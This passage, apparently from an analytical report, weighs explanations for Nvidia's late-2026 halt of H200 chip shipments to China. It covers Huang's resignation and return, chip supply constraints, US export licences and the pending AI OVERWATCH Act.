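If Nvidia had stopped shipments only because Huang left, it might have resumed them when he came back. He was chief executive again by 3 December, and Nvidia had not announced any new shipments to China by then. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the committee was still in place and Congress was about to vote on new chip controls, so Huang would have had good reasons to wait even if he wanted to resume shipments.

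#### Better uses for the supply

Nvidia could afford the halt because demand for its chips exceeded supply. In August, when the company expected revenue to grow by 70% in its next fiscal year, Huang said that "the unconstrained growth would be a lot higher", meaning that Nvidia could sell more chips if it could make more. In November the company raised its forecast to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

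The January rule requires Nvidia to certify that newly produced H200s for China take no foundry capacity from American companies' chips (Federal Register, 2026). That becomes harder to promise as Blackwell and Rubin chips become harder for those companies to get.

The shortage of newer chips is a good explanation for why Nvidia might stop making H200s for China, but not for why it would stop shipping finished ones, which need no more manufacturing capacity. Nvidia could have diverted the finished chips to other customers, but none of the November reports described it doing so. The shortage also built up gradually over the year, so it doesn't explain the timing of the halt.

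### Developments up to December

After the halt, Nvidia could still legally resume shipping if it wanted to and Beijing agreed, because BIS had not withdrawn the licences it granted for H200 sales and its export licences normally last four years. The main threat to the licences is the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose April version would have cancelled them.

Tao and Chi reported that Nvidia's board had ruled out Huang's return as chief executive shortly after he resigned, but he was back within three weeks. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he had no current H200 sales to China to defend, but he still supported selling the chips there.

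Investors should learn more when Nvidia reports its results for the current quarter, probably in late February 2027. A large write-down of Hopper inventory would suggest that the company does not expect to sell it in China, or at a good price anywhere else. If there is no write-down, Nvidia has probably found other buyers or still expects to.
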